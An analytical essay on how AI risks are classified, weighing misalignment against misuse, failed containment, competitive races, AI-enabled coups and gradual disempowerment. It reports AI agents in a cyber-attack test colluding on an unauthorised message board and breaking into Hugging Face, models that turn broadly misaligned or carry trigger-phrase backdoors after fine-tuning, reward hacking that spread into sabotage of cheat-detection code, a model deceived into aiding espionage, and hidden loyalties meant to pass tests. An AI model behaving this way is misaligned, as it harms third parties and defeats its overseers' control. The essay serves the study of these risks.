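People keep producing new lists of AI risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 edition added nine documents and about 200 categories of risk. Slattery and colleagues sort the repository's risks in two ways. One scheme classifies them by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. They adapted this scheme from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification, and Hendrycks and colleagues also took their four causes from it.

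The documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, with the rest unclear or due to both. Intentional and unintentional harms each make up 35%. Most of the risks (62%) arise after release, and 13% arise before it.

The other scheme sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Misalignment is one subdomain, called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It accounts for 7% of the risks and appears in 49% of the documents. Lack of capability or robustness, which is close to what other authors call mistakes, accounts for 8% of the risks and appears in 56% of the documents. The whole domain of malicious actors and misuse accounts for 16% of the risks and appears in 73% of the documents. Risks from AI agents interacting with one another appear in only 7% of the documents.

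These figures count entries in the repository, which doesn't record how likely or how bad each risk is. A document that lists ten kinds of discrimination adds ten times as many entries as one that warns of human extinction in a single paragraph. A defender of the umbrella framing therefore can't use the figures to show that misalignment is 7% of the problem. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because one person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would put new risks in the same categories.

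The repository offers better evidence that misalignment needs a place in lists of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 classification of language-model risks, which had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious uses. When they tried to sort all the risks into it, those involving the safety and failures of AI systems were among the most common that didn't fit, so they added a seventh domain for them. Misalignment still overlaps with other risks within that domain. Its subdomain for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyber attacks, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures.

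### When alignment contains the rest

Ji and colleagues start instead with alignment, which they define as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They list four aims for it: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Robustness means that a system keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Interpretability means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Their survey covers methods of training systems to be aligned and methods of checking whether they are, and it includes governance among the methods of checking.

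Sources disagree about where the same research belongs, which looks like a direct counterexample to the umbrella framing. The MIT repository lists lack of robustness and lack of transparency as separate subdomains alongside misalignment, but Ji and colleagues place the corresponding research inside alignment. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as a tool that strengthens other defences. The same interpretability project could therefore belong to three different fields, depending on the classification.

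The survey classifies the aims of research rather than dangers, though, so it doesn't show that all dangers are forms of misalignment. It also covers a fairly narrow range of dangers. When the MIT team coded the survey, it found risks in only three of the 24 subdomains: misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness. The aim of ethicality might cover a model's refusal to help a thief, but nothing the model has learned can stop a thief who steals the model and retrains it. Ji and colleagues would have to rely on governance to cover that case, and "alignment" would then mean much the same as "AI safety".

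The categories can still be useful despite these overlaps. When a harm belongs to two areas, Shah and colleagues suggest applying the remedies from both. That works if people use the list to check for omissions, but less well if a company uses it to decide which team is responsible. In July 2026, several teams could have claimed the same incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 somebody broke into its systems, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, as it recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their ability to carry out cyber attacks.

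METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

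On one reading, this is misalignment. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and they did so while pursuing something other than the task it had set. The case resembles the boat that collected points without finishing the race, except that the agents did real damage. The remedy would be to change the training so that agents learn to respect limits even when crossing them would help their score.

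A security engineer might see a failure of containment. The agents should not have been able to reach each other or the outside world, whatever they were trying to do, and with better barriers they would have caused only a failed test. The remedies would be stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a quicker way to shut everything down. Poor containment explains how far the harm spread, but not why the agents behaved as they did.

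A third reading is that the test was at fault. Its designers had asked the agents to find ways into computer systems, and the agents put a good deal of effort into learning how the scoring worked. METR's finding about motive can support this reading, because an agent may want to understand a scoring program without wanting to cheat. A student who breaks into the staff room to read the marking scheme may hope to cheat, or may be unsure what the examiner wants. If the agents were unsure, clearer instructions and a more transparent score might have removed the reason for the attack.

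Each explanation identifies something that contributed, but some remedies would help more widely than others. Improving the test would fix only that test. Better containment would help with all tests, but much less with agents that companies have released to work on the open internet, which need access to other people's systems to be useful. Customers often write unclear instructions, so an agent that responds to them by breaking into a third party's computers is dangerous well beyond the laboratory. Misalignment is therefore the most worrying of the three explanations, but not necessarily the best supported, because motives are harder to establish than security flaws, and METR said only what the motive seemed to be.

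The number of agents also raises the question of whether the problem was structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference, and with some 700 attackers it probably wouldn't have. What happened on the message board is what the MIT repository calls collusion, or unwanted cooperation between AI agents that lets them get round safeguards. But unlike savers at a failing bank, the agents may have run on the same underlying model. If so, retraining it would change all of them at once, and a problem that looked structural would have a single source.

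Lists of risks had not prepared people very well for this case. It arose during testing, which usually comes before release, and involved many agents acting together. Both features are among the less common ones in the MIT repository.

### Bad training data and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues report an experiment that blurs the distinction between misuse, where a person has bad intentions, and misalignment, where a machine does. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the future of humanity.

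They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the modified model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

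Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had openly asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. It apparently depended on the examples showing the kind of assistant that would insert flaws unasked. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model misbehaved when it saw the phrase and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have passed it as safe.

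Other teams obtained the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in 2026, they reported rates as high as 50% in some models. These figures count written answers to questions chosen to bring out bad behaviour, from models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. They are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would behave this way.

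Suppose a criminal trains a model to write flawed code because he wants to plant weaknesses in other people's software. This is misuse. But the model may also give harmful advice to anyone who uses it, including him, which he never asked for. His bad intent led to the training, but the model has acquired a harmful disposition that no longer depends on what he wants. If a careless company had bought the same data and trained the model on it without checking it, the model would have turned out the same, even though nobody intended any harm.

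The definitions can handle this case if they are applied one step at a time. The criminal misuses the training process, and the result is a misaligned model. But the case contradicts the assumption that each harm has a single category and that the category determines what people should do. Checking who may retrain a model and with what data is normally a defence against misuse, and here it would also prevent misalignment. The MIT repository allows for such cases, since its entry for misaligned goals includes the possibility that people introduce them during design and development.

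There are remedies for emergent misalignment as well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity in affected models that they associated with a "toxic persona", as if the model had learned to play a villain. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. That is encouraging, but somebody has to notice the damage before they can apply the remedy.

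A later experiment at Anthropic did not use harmful examples written by researchers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, much as mentioning a computer-security class had done in the experiment by Betley and colleagues.

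If badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat, and cheating can spread into sabotage, then faulty test design can cause misalignment, and both could help explain the Hugging Face incident. An experiment at another company can't show whether that happened to OpenAI's agents.

### A case of plain misuse

Some cases are much easier to place. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using its AI model, Claude, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It called the group GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

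Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points in each operation, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic closed their accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. This description comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that would let outsiders check it.

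Every list that has a category for misuse would put the case there. People with bad intentions gave the orders, against the developer's wishes, and the remedy was to find those people and cut them off. How much Claude did by itself doesn't change this. Claude may even have been aligned in Paul Christiano's sense, like the payment agent that obeyed a thief. The spies had lied to it about their purpose, so a model with better values would have had the same difficulty unless it could see through the lie.

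Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. A more reliable model would have been more useful to the spies, even though the lists of risks include unreliability as a danger.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes a similar argument about alignment. It argues that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely by making systems easier for people to direct. It adds that some methods could, in principle, reduce one danger without increasing the other. Classifying misuse as a kind of misalignment would make this conflict hard to see. GTG-1002 gives a practical reason to look for it, because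 the spies needed a capable system that would follow their instructions, which a company had already built.

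## Which risks would remain if AI systems were aligned?

The main argument for the umbrella framing is that aligning AI systems would not be enough to make them safe. Suppose researchers had completely solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what the person or organisation directing it wanted and had no hidden aims. The systems would still make mistakes, though testing and greater skill would make these rarer. The other risks would come from what people told the systems to do and from the combined effects of everybody using them at once.

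### Misuse by whoever is in charge

A capable AI system with perfect intent alignment would do whatever its operator intended, so it would help any criminal who had access to it. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to pretend that they were testing their clients' defences. If Claude had been aligned only with its operators, the spies could have told the truth and received the same help.

A developer can avoid this by aligning the system with its own wishes, so that the system refuses requests the developer disapproves of, but the outcome then depends on the developer. Krueger (2023), in a short talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, compared the two arrangements in a thought experiment. If everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, many people would start exploiting weaknesses in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. AI that obeys its users might have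 a similar effect. Krueger thought the result could look a little like anarchy, though people might adapt if the change were smooth enough. AI that obeys its developer would be more like only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up smarter, and would concentrate power among very few people.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can increase misuse. They assume that AGI would surpass people at practically every kind of intellectual work, would pursue goals, and could overpower humanity if it tried. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend would have a reason to try, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An AGI that shared a group's goals would let that group overpower everyone else. To carry out a long plan, though, the group would need the AGI to follow it reliably, which requires a good deal of alignment.

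They don't think the choice between misalignment and misuse is a strict dilemma. If an AGI were aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no outsiders to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a would-be dictator, or it could be dangerous in itself and still obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order. The risks also depend on whether alignment lasts. A system with "static" alignment shares a group's goals today but may not follow when the group changes its mind. A system with "dynamic" alignment keeps up with the group's goals, which lowers the risk of an AI takeover but makes long, complicated misuse easier.

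Whether alignment research makes misuse more likely depends on the method. Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a chatbot more useful to someone who wants to make a poison. Harmlessness training counters this, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Another method, representation engineering, alters the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. It can make a model more or less honest, so both safety teams and fraudsters could use it. But it requires access to the model's inner workings, which normally only the developer has, unless it publishes the model or someone steals it.

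The same problem affects corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after building it. Safety researchers usually want this property, and it protects against designers' mistakes, but anyone who gains the ability to make corrections can use it to give the system a new purpose. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would be harder to hijack, but its designers would also have more trouble fixing it.

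Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative because most of their evidence is about chatbots, while the conclusion is about AGI. They also don't estimate how much alignment would change the risk of an AI takeover or of misuse. A method that halved the chance of a takeover and made misuse slightly easier would surely be worth having. They accept that alignment could be worthwhile even if it always increased misuse. Their argument undermines the assumption that progress on alignment always improves safety, but it isn't a reason to abandon alignment.

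### Coups without soldiers

Obedient AI may be most dangerous in the hands of people who already have authority. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them might refuse an order. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI more capable than people would remove this obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

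Forethought describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests but answer to the people who made them. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and use the systems' superhuman skill at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attacks to gain power until a coup became possible. Forethought's summary names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about what would-be dictators have needed from other people in the past.

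The general's machines are perfectly aligned with him, so better intent alignment would not stop him. The robots support the case for AI safety as the umbrella field less clearly. Their makers would call them aligned, but the army would have bought machines that have a hidden goal and behave well only during tests. Alignment researchers fear the same thing from systems that acquire their own goals in training, and a method for finding hidden goals might detect both kinds. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties.

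They also recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, however, that publishing a powerful model makes it harder for a few people to monopolise it but gives many more people a chance to misuse it. Giving access to a few bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature and the courts, seems a better compromise.

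Outside the thought experiment, where alignment is imperfect, a human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A general who had replaced his soldiers with AI systems would have no human army to stop those systems if they tried to seize power themselves.

### Safeguards that cost too much

Developers with no wish to harm anyone might still leave out safeguards they know about. Krueger gave an economic reason in his talk. If a company makes its system less likely to kill everyone, everyone benefits but the company alone pays. He imagined a system that could earn a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. With about eight billion people alive, that chance is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths, none of which would appear in the company's accounts. If companies took a million such gambles independently, the chance that at least one would destroy the world would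 be about 63%.

Krueger also described a "ditch of danger" in AI development. Nobody has much reason to release a very badly aligned system, because it does little useful work. As its alignment improves, it becomes useful before anyone can trust it, and its developer is then strongly tempted to release it. Partial progress on alignment could therefore make the world less safe for a time.

A system in the ditch is imperfectly aligned, so strictly it falls outside the thought experiment. But even if alignment were perfect, competition would weaken other safeguards, such as human review, which is Krueger's example. An organisation may need weeks to discuss a result and choose the next step, while an AI system could take that step in milliseconds. A company that waits for its staff will fall behind one that doesn't, and an aligned system will skip the review if its owner tells it to. Uber's engineers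 switched off their car's emergency brake under similar pressure, and aligning the brake better would not have helped.

Measures against such races would reduce several dangers at once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list slower development of the most dangerous kinds of AI, independent risk assessments before release, and clear liability for harm. They call these "uniform improvements" because each measure plausibly reduces the risk of AI takeover or the risk of misuse without increasing the other. They think this is a good but not conclusive reason to give such measures more weight than narrowly technical work.

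### One person and one machine, or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already explained more generally why aligning one machine with one person leaves other problems open. They treat using AI as delegating tasks to machines. To delegate successfully, people need to understand a system, instruct it, and regain control if their instructions fail. All of this becomes harder with more people or more systems, so they divide delegation into four cases, based on whether there are one or several people and one or several systems, and give the number of people first. An organisation can count as one person if it is united enough.

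| Case | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single: one person, one system | A shop owner has an agent that pays suppliers | Does the agent try to do what the owner wants? |
| Single/multi: one person, several systems | The owner adds agents that order stock and set prices | Each follows its instructions, but together they may order more than the shop can pay for |
| Multi/single: several people, one system | Two partners who disagree about borrowing share an agent | Whose wishes should the agent follow? |
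| Multi/multi: several people, several systems | Savers' agents all withdraw money from the same bank | Each serves its owner, and together they ruin the bank |

Most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger found this understandable, since that case is the simplest to think about and nobody has solved it. They also expected results there to help with the other cases. But they doubted that the world would stay in the single/single case for long, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators will also have a commercial incentive to sell copies, and rivals will have good reasons to imitate it.

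Critch and Krueger give evidence for and against the hope that people would cope without much preparation. In 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bans them. But on 6 May 2010, trading programs run by competing firms helped cause a "flash crash" in the American stock market. They don't predict which example will be the better guide, but they think it wise to work on the multi/multi case before a crisis makes the answers necessary. The difference in speed supports their view, because diplomats had years to deal with the ozone layer, whereas most of the flash crash was over within an hour. People can only deal with events that fast by setting up rules beforehand.

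### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose their influence without a coup. In one ARCHES scenario, idealistic founders set up fully automated companies to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other automated companies move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until together the companies can maintain and expand an economy without people. Humanity then has nothing to trade that the companies need.

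Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. They argue that a machine economy could be prepotent even if nobody built it as a single system. Its waste and resource use would be dangerous by default, because people need oxygen, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on Mars.

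*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger also co-authored, extends this reasoning to states and cultures. It begins with two reasons why large social systems serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Such an economy produces what people want largely because people do the work and spend the money.

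If AI systems became better or cheaper than people at nearly every job, firms that insisted on human staff and careful human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for work that a machine would soon do, which would make employers still more dependent on machines. Early wage gains could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete.

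Governments would also need people less. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, which gives them reasons to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded largely by revenue such as oil money and can be less responsive to their citizens. Human police officers can refuse an order or sympathise with a crowd, but an obedient automated force would do neither. With good enough surveillance, a government might stop protests before they began.

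The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm ideas can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread through people who found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that harmful ideas could spread without human followers.

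Changes in one area could make it harder to resist changes in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens who used to finance the state would now depend on it, so they would need more power over it but have less. People might end up comfortable but without influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

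People could gradually lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and companies, governments and customers responded sensibly to their own incentives. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this outcome, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to do so. They propose limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic processes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.

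The owners of aligned AI systems might lose control even if they tried to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't guarantee power in times of rapid change. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example better supports the worry that power will pass to a few people than the worry that all of humanity will lose it.

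The owners could also ask their aligned AI systems for advice. One might warn a chief executive that automating her company would help make everyone powerless, including her. She would still be at a disadvantage if she held back while her competitors carried on, so the warning would help only if they could all agree to hold back. Aligned AI might make such agreements easier to reach, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests in a fast-moving economy.

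*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of all essential work, they could halt the economy by striking. The long stability of labour's share of GDP also shows that a century of new machinery did not have the predicted effect. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could take over both. That is a reasonable forecast, but history can't confirm it, and the case for gradual disempowerment is strongest if AI replaces people almost everywhere.

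### What "aligned" has to mean

All these arguments assume intent alignment. Value alignment would rule out many of these risks by definition, because a system that acted on values good for people generally would not help a thief, join a general's coup or put people out of work and leave them to starve. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" even more broadly, to include how far an economy or a state gives people what they want. By their definition, gradual disempowerment is a failure of societies' alignment.

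The disagreement in one online exchange depended on which of these meanings was in use. A writer argued that three problems would remain after researchers solved alignment: developers would race one another, the winner might dominate everyone else, and people would lose their economic leverage. A reader replied that any company that knows how to align its AI will do so, because a company that fails will die along with everyone else. The reader added that if AI is aligned with human values, people don't need to keep economic control, because the AI will use the economy for their benefit.

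The writer pointed out that these replies rely on different kinds of alignment. Fear of death gives a company a reason to build AI that serves the company, but not AI that serves everyone, because a system devoted to its creators' interests could be good for them and bad for everyone else. The reader agreed, and admitted to having used "alignment" in two senses. If it meant only that AI serves its creators, the reader now thought, the economic problem became a problem of power, since whoever won the race would control the AI that ran the economy. The winners might choose to let everyone vote on what the AI should do, but nobody could force them to.

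Value alignment would remove most of the remaining risks, but companies have weaker reasons to build it because customers pay for systems that do what they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that few people want an assistant that deliberately resists their requests, and that companies and governments have an incentive to favour their own interests over other people's.

One value-aligned system would not be enough to prevent misuse, since a thief could retrain it or use the same methods to align another system with malicious goals. Either every powerful system would have to be value-aligned, or the value-aligned ones would have to keep the others in check. Guaranteeing either outcome would require security, laws and international agreements, which make up much of the work that the umbrella framing includes in AI safety.

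### Could a superintelligence solve the rest?

Another reply is that people only need to get alignment right, because a well-aligned superintelligence could then solve the other problems. It might design better institutions, detect plots or work out how to share wealth. Critch and Krueger accept that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. If this reply is right, alignment deserves priority even though it is not sufficient on its own.

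The reply that aligned AI could help solve the other problems works only if those problems can wait and the people controlling the AI ask it for help. A coup could happen as soon as the first such system existed, and the plotters would be the people giving the system orders, so they would not ask it how to prevent one. A company racing its competitors might not have time to ask, and a government that already depended on AI revenue might prefer not to know.

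One forum author accepts that alignment would leave serious problems, and argues that conventional research will not solve these "post-alignment problems" in time either. The author's list includes misuse, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and humanity acting on mistaken moral beliefs. If AI transforms the world within a decade, researchers would have to deal with all of them by then, because failing at even one could be catastrophic. Some resemble philosophical questions that people have made little progress on in 300 years.

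This author would rather look for ways to improve the odds on all the problems together, and on balance favours pausing the development of the most advanced AI, but doubts that a pause is achievable. Another possibility is to build AI about as capable as people, then use it to work on the problems before going further. A reader objected that if people can solve a problem, AI of that level can too. The author had already answered part of this objection in the essay, arguing that AI may become good at AI research before philosophy, because checking whether a program works is easier than checking whether a moral theory is right. People might also ignore a correct answer, as the author thinks they do with factory farming, which persists despite near-agreement among moral philosophers that it is wrong.

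The pessimism is more justified for some of these problems than for others. Nobody knows how to tell whether humanity is making a vast moral mistake. But governments have long experience of dividing command over armed forces, auditing suppliers and avoiding dependence on a single supplier, and the main safeguards against AI-enabled coups apply that experience to AI. The difficulty with coups is getting powerful people to adopt the safeguards, which more research alone will not achieve.

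### Safety without alignment

People might also stay safe without solving alignment if they contain AI systems and treat them as untrusted insiders. AI control researchers design safeguards this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest this approach partly because it needn't give anyone the precise control over an AI's behaviour that makes large-scale misuse possible. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety" to look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone that control.

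A misaligned system's design may also affect how much use it has for unlimited power. It would have less use for such power if its goal were closed-ended, such as having fun tonight, than if its goal were open-ended, such as maximising pleasure, which has no limit in time or space. A system that follows habits suited to particular situations and doesn't make long plans might also have less use for it. But both ideas still need testing in complex environments, and an AGI would probably be able to plan.

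Containment makes an AI system less useful. An isolated system can't answer a company's emails, and each outside connection that makes it more valuable also gives it another way to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Competition would push companies to loosen containment a little more each time nothing went wrong.

The surest way to avoid the dangers of a prepotent AI is not to build one. Critch and Krueger say that humanity could agree never to allow it, and ask why people shouldn't build highly beneficial AI that falls short of prepotence. Krueger went further in his talk, saying that people might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing. He was not optimistic about this. He said scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly forty years, but there was still no such agreement about AI. Even a perfectly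 observed ban on more powerful systems would leave existing ones in use, and criminals could keep using them to write malware.

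## Why do some researchers keep misalignment at the centre?

Many researchers who put misalignment at the centre doubt that humanity will ever reach a world of aligned AI, though they can accept that coups, misuse and gradual disempowerment would remain dangerous there. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (October 2022), Nate Soares wrote that he expected humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI, and that researchers were nowhere near knowing how to avoid it.

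Soares is now president of MIRI, which has become blunter since then. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (February 2025). That September, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI (May 2026) still called catastrophe the most likely result of building such a system with present methods.

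Researchers who put misalignment first give four arguments, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The first is that the harm would be total and irreversible. The second is that no other problem would matter once people had lost control. The third is that the technical problem is very hard and no existing institution deals with it. The fourth is that a field with a broad remit would spend its effort on easier problems.

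### "Safe" with a 50% chance of disaster

Soares complains that "safety" covers only part of the problem. He wants AI to lead to very good outcomes in the long run, which requires more than not killing everyone. He thinks humanity should build superintelligence eventually. He also finds that people who talk about safety often want to avoid every risk, which ordinary engineers don't try to do.

Soares's own threshold for calling an AGI safe is low. He would call it safe even if its release had up to a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He took the threshold from "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky that MIRI publishes on its website. Yudkowsky wanted to correct readers who thought he was asking for a mathematical proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He would accept any method that gave a significant chance that anyone would survive, and he thought researchers were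 not on course to achieve even that.

Both men expect that a project that got the risk below 50% could reduce it much further without much difficulty. Soares compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can easily improve. The comparison is weak, because engineers can run a circuit many times and take the majority answer, but nobody could do that with a machine that might kill everyone on its first run. He may mean only that people who understood the problem well enough to get the risk below 50% would understand it well enough to reduce it further.

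The threshold for harm is low, but the system also has to be very capable. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks five other projects could build a world-destroying AI within about two years of the first being able to. The first AGI would therefore have to perform a "pivotal" task that prevented anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the system would need to be.

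One reader of *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* replied that safety is an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and careful deployment. Soares's threshold makes sense if one machine's first deployment decides the outcome, but the reader's layers better describe what would keep people alive if many systems gradually become more powerful over years.

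### Harm that nobody could undo

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous with almost any goal other than human welfare. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and remove anyone who might interfere. It might also kill people without trying to if it expanded its factories so quickly that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

MIRI expects the machine to win any conflict. At a minimum, MIRI imagines the machine as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which would give them nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to find ways to need fewer.

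Engineers normally learn from failure, but Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with landing a spacecraft. A failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again.

This argument can persuade people whose estimate of the risk is far below MIRI's 90%. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people amounts to 10 million. The gap is much larger if one also counts the future generations who would never be born.

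But the argument from irreversibility applies to every risk of extinction or permanent tyranny. An engineered pandemic that killed everybody would be just as final, and so might a dictatorship with an army of obedient machines. Irreversibility is a good reason to prioritise existential risks over deepfakes, but not to prioritise misalignment over other existential risks.

It also applies only to misaligned systems that are strong enough to overpower people. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage, but people discovered what had happened and could change how they tested the next system. Yudkowsky doubts such lessons will carry over, because he expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already too dangerous to experiment on. For example, an AI might try to overpower its makers only once it has a real chance of succeeding. He also thinks AI may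 gain ability so fast that several safeguards fail at once. If progress is more gradual, developers should see many survivable failures before a fatal one.

### Does alignment have to come first?

If hostile machines take control, it will no longer matter whether people solved cybercrime or unemployment. Researchers who keep misalignment at the centre conclude that alignment should come first. But a good outcome also requires that nobody uses aligned AI to seize power or start a catastrophic war, so alignment is one of several necessary conditions.

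A small model shows why alignment can be necessary for a good outcome without being the top priority. Let *a* be the chance that alignment holds, and *b* the chance that people handle the other risks if it does. The chance of a good outcome is then *a* × *b*. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Starting estimates | Chance of a good outcome | After adding 0.1 to *a* | After adding 0.1 to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
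| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
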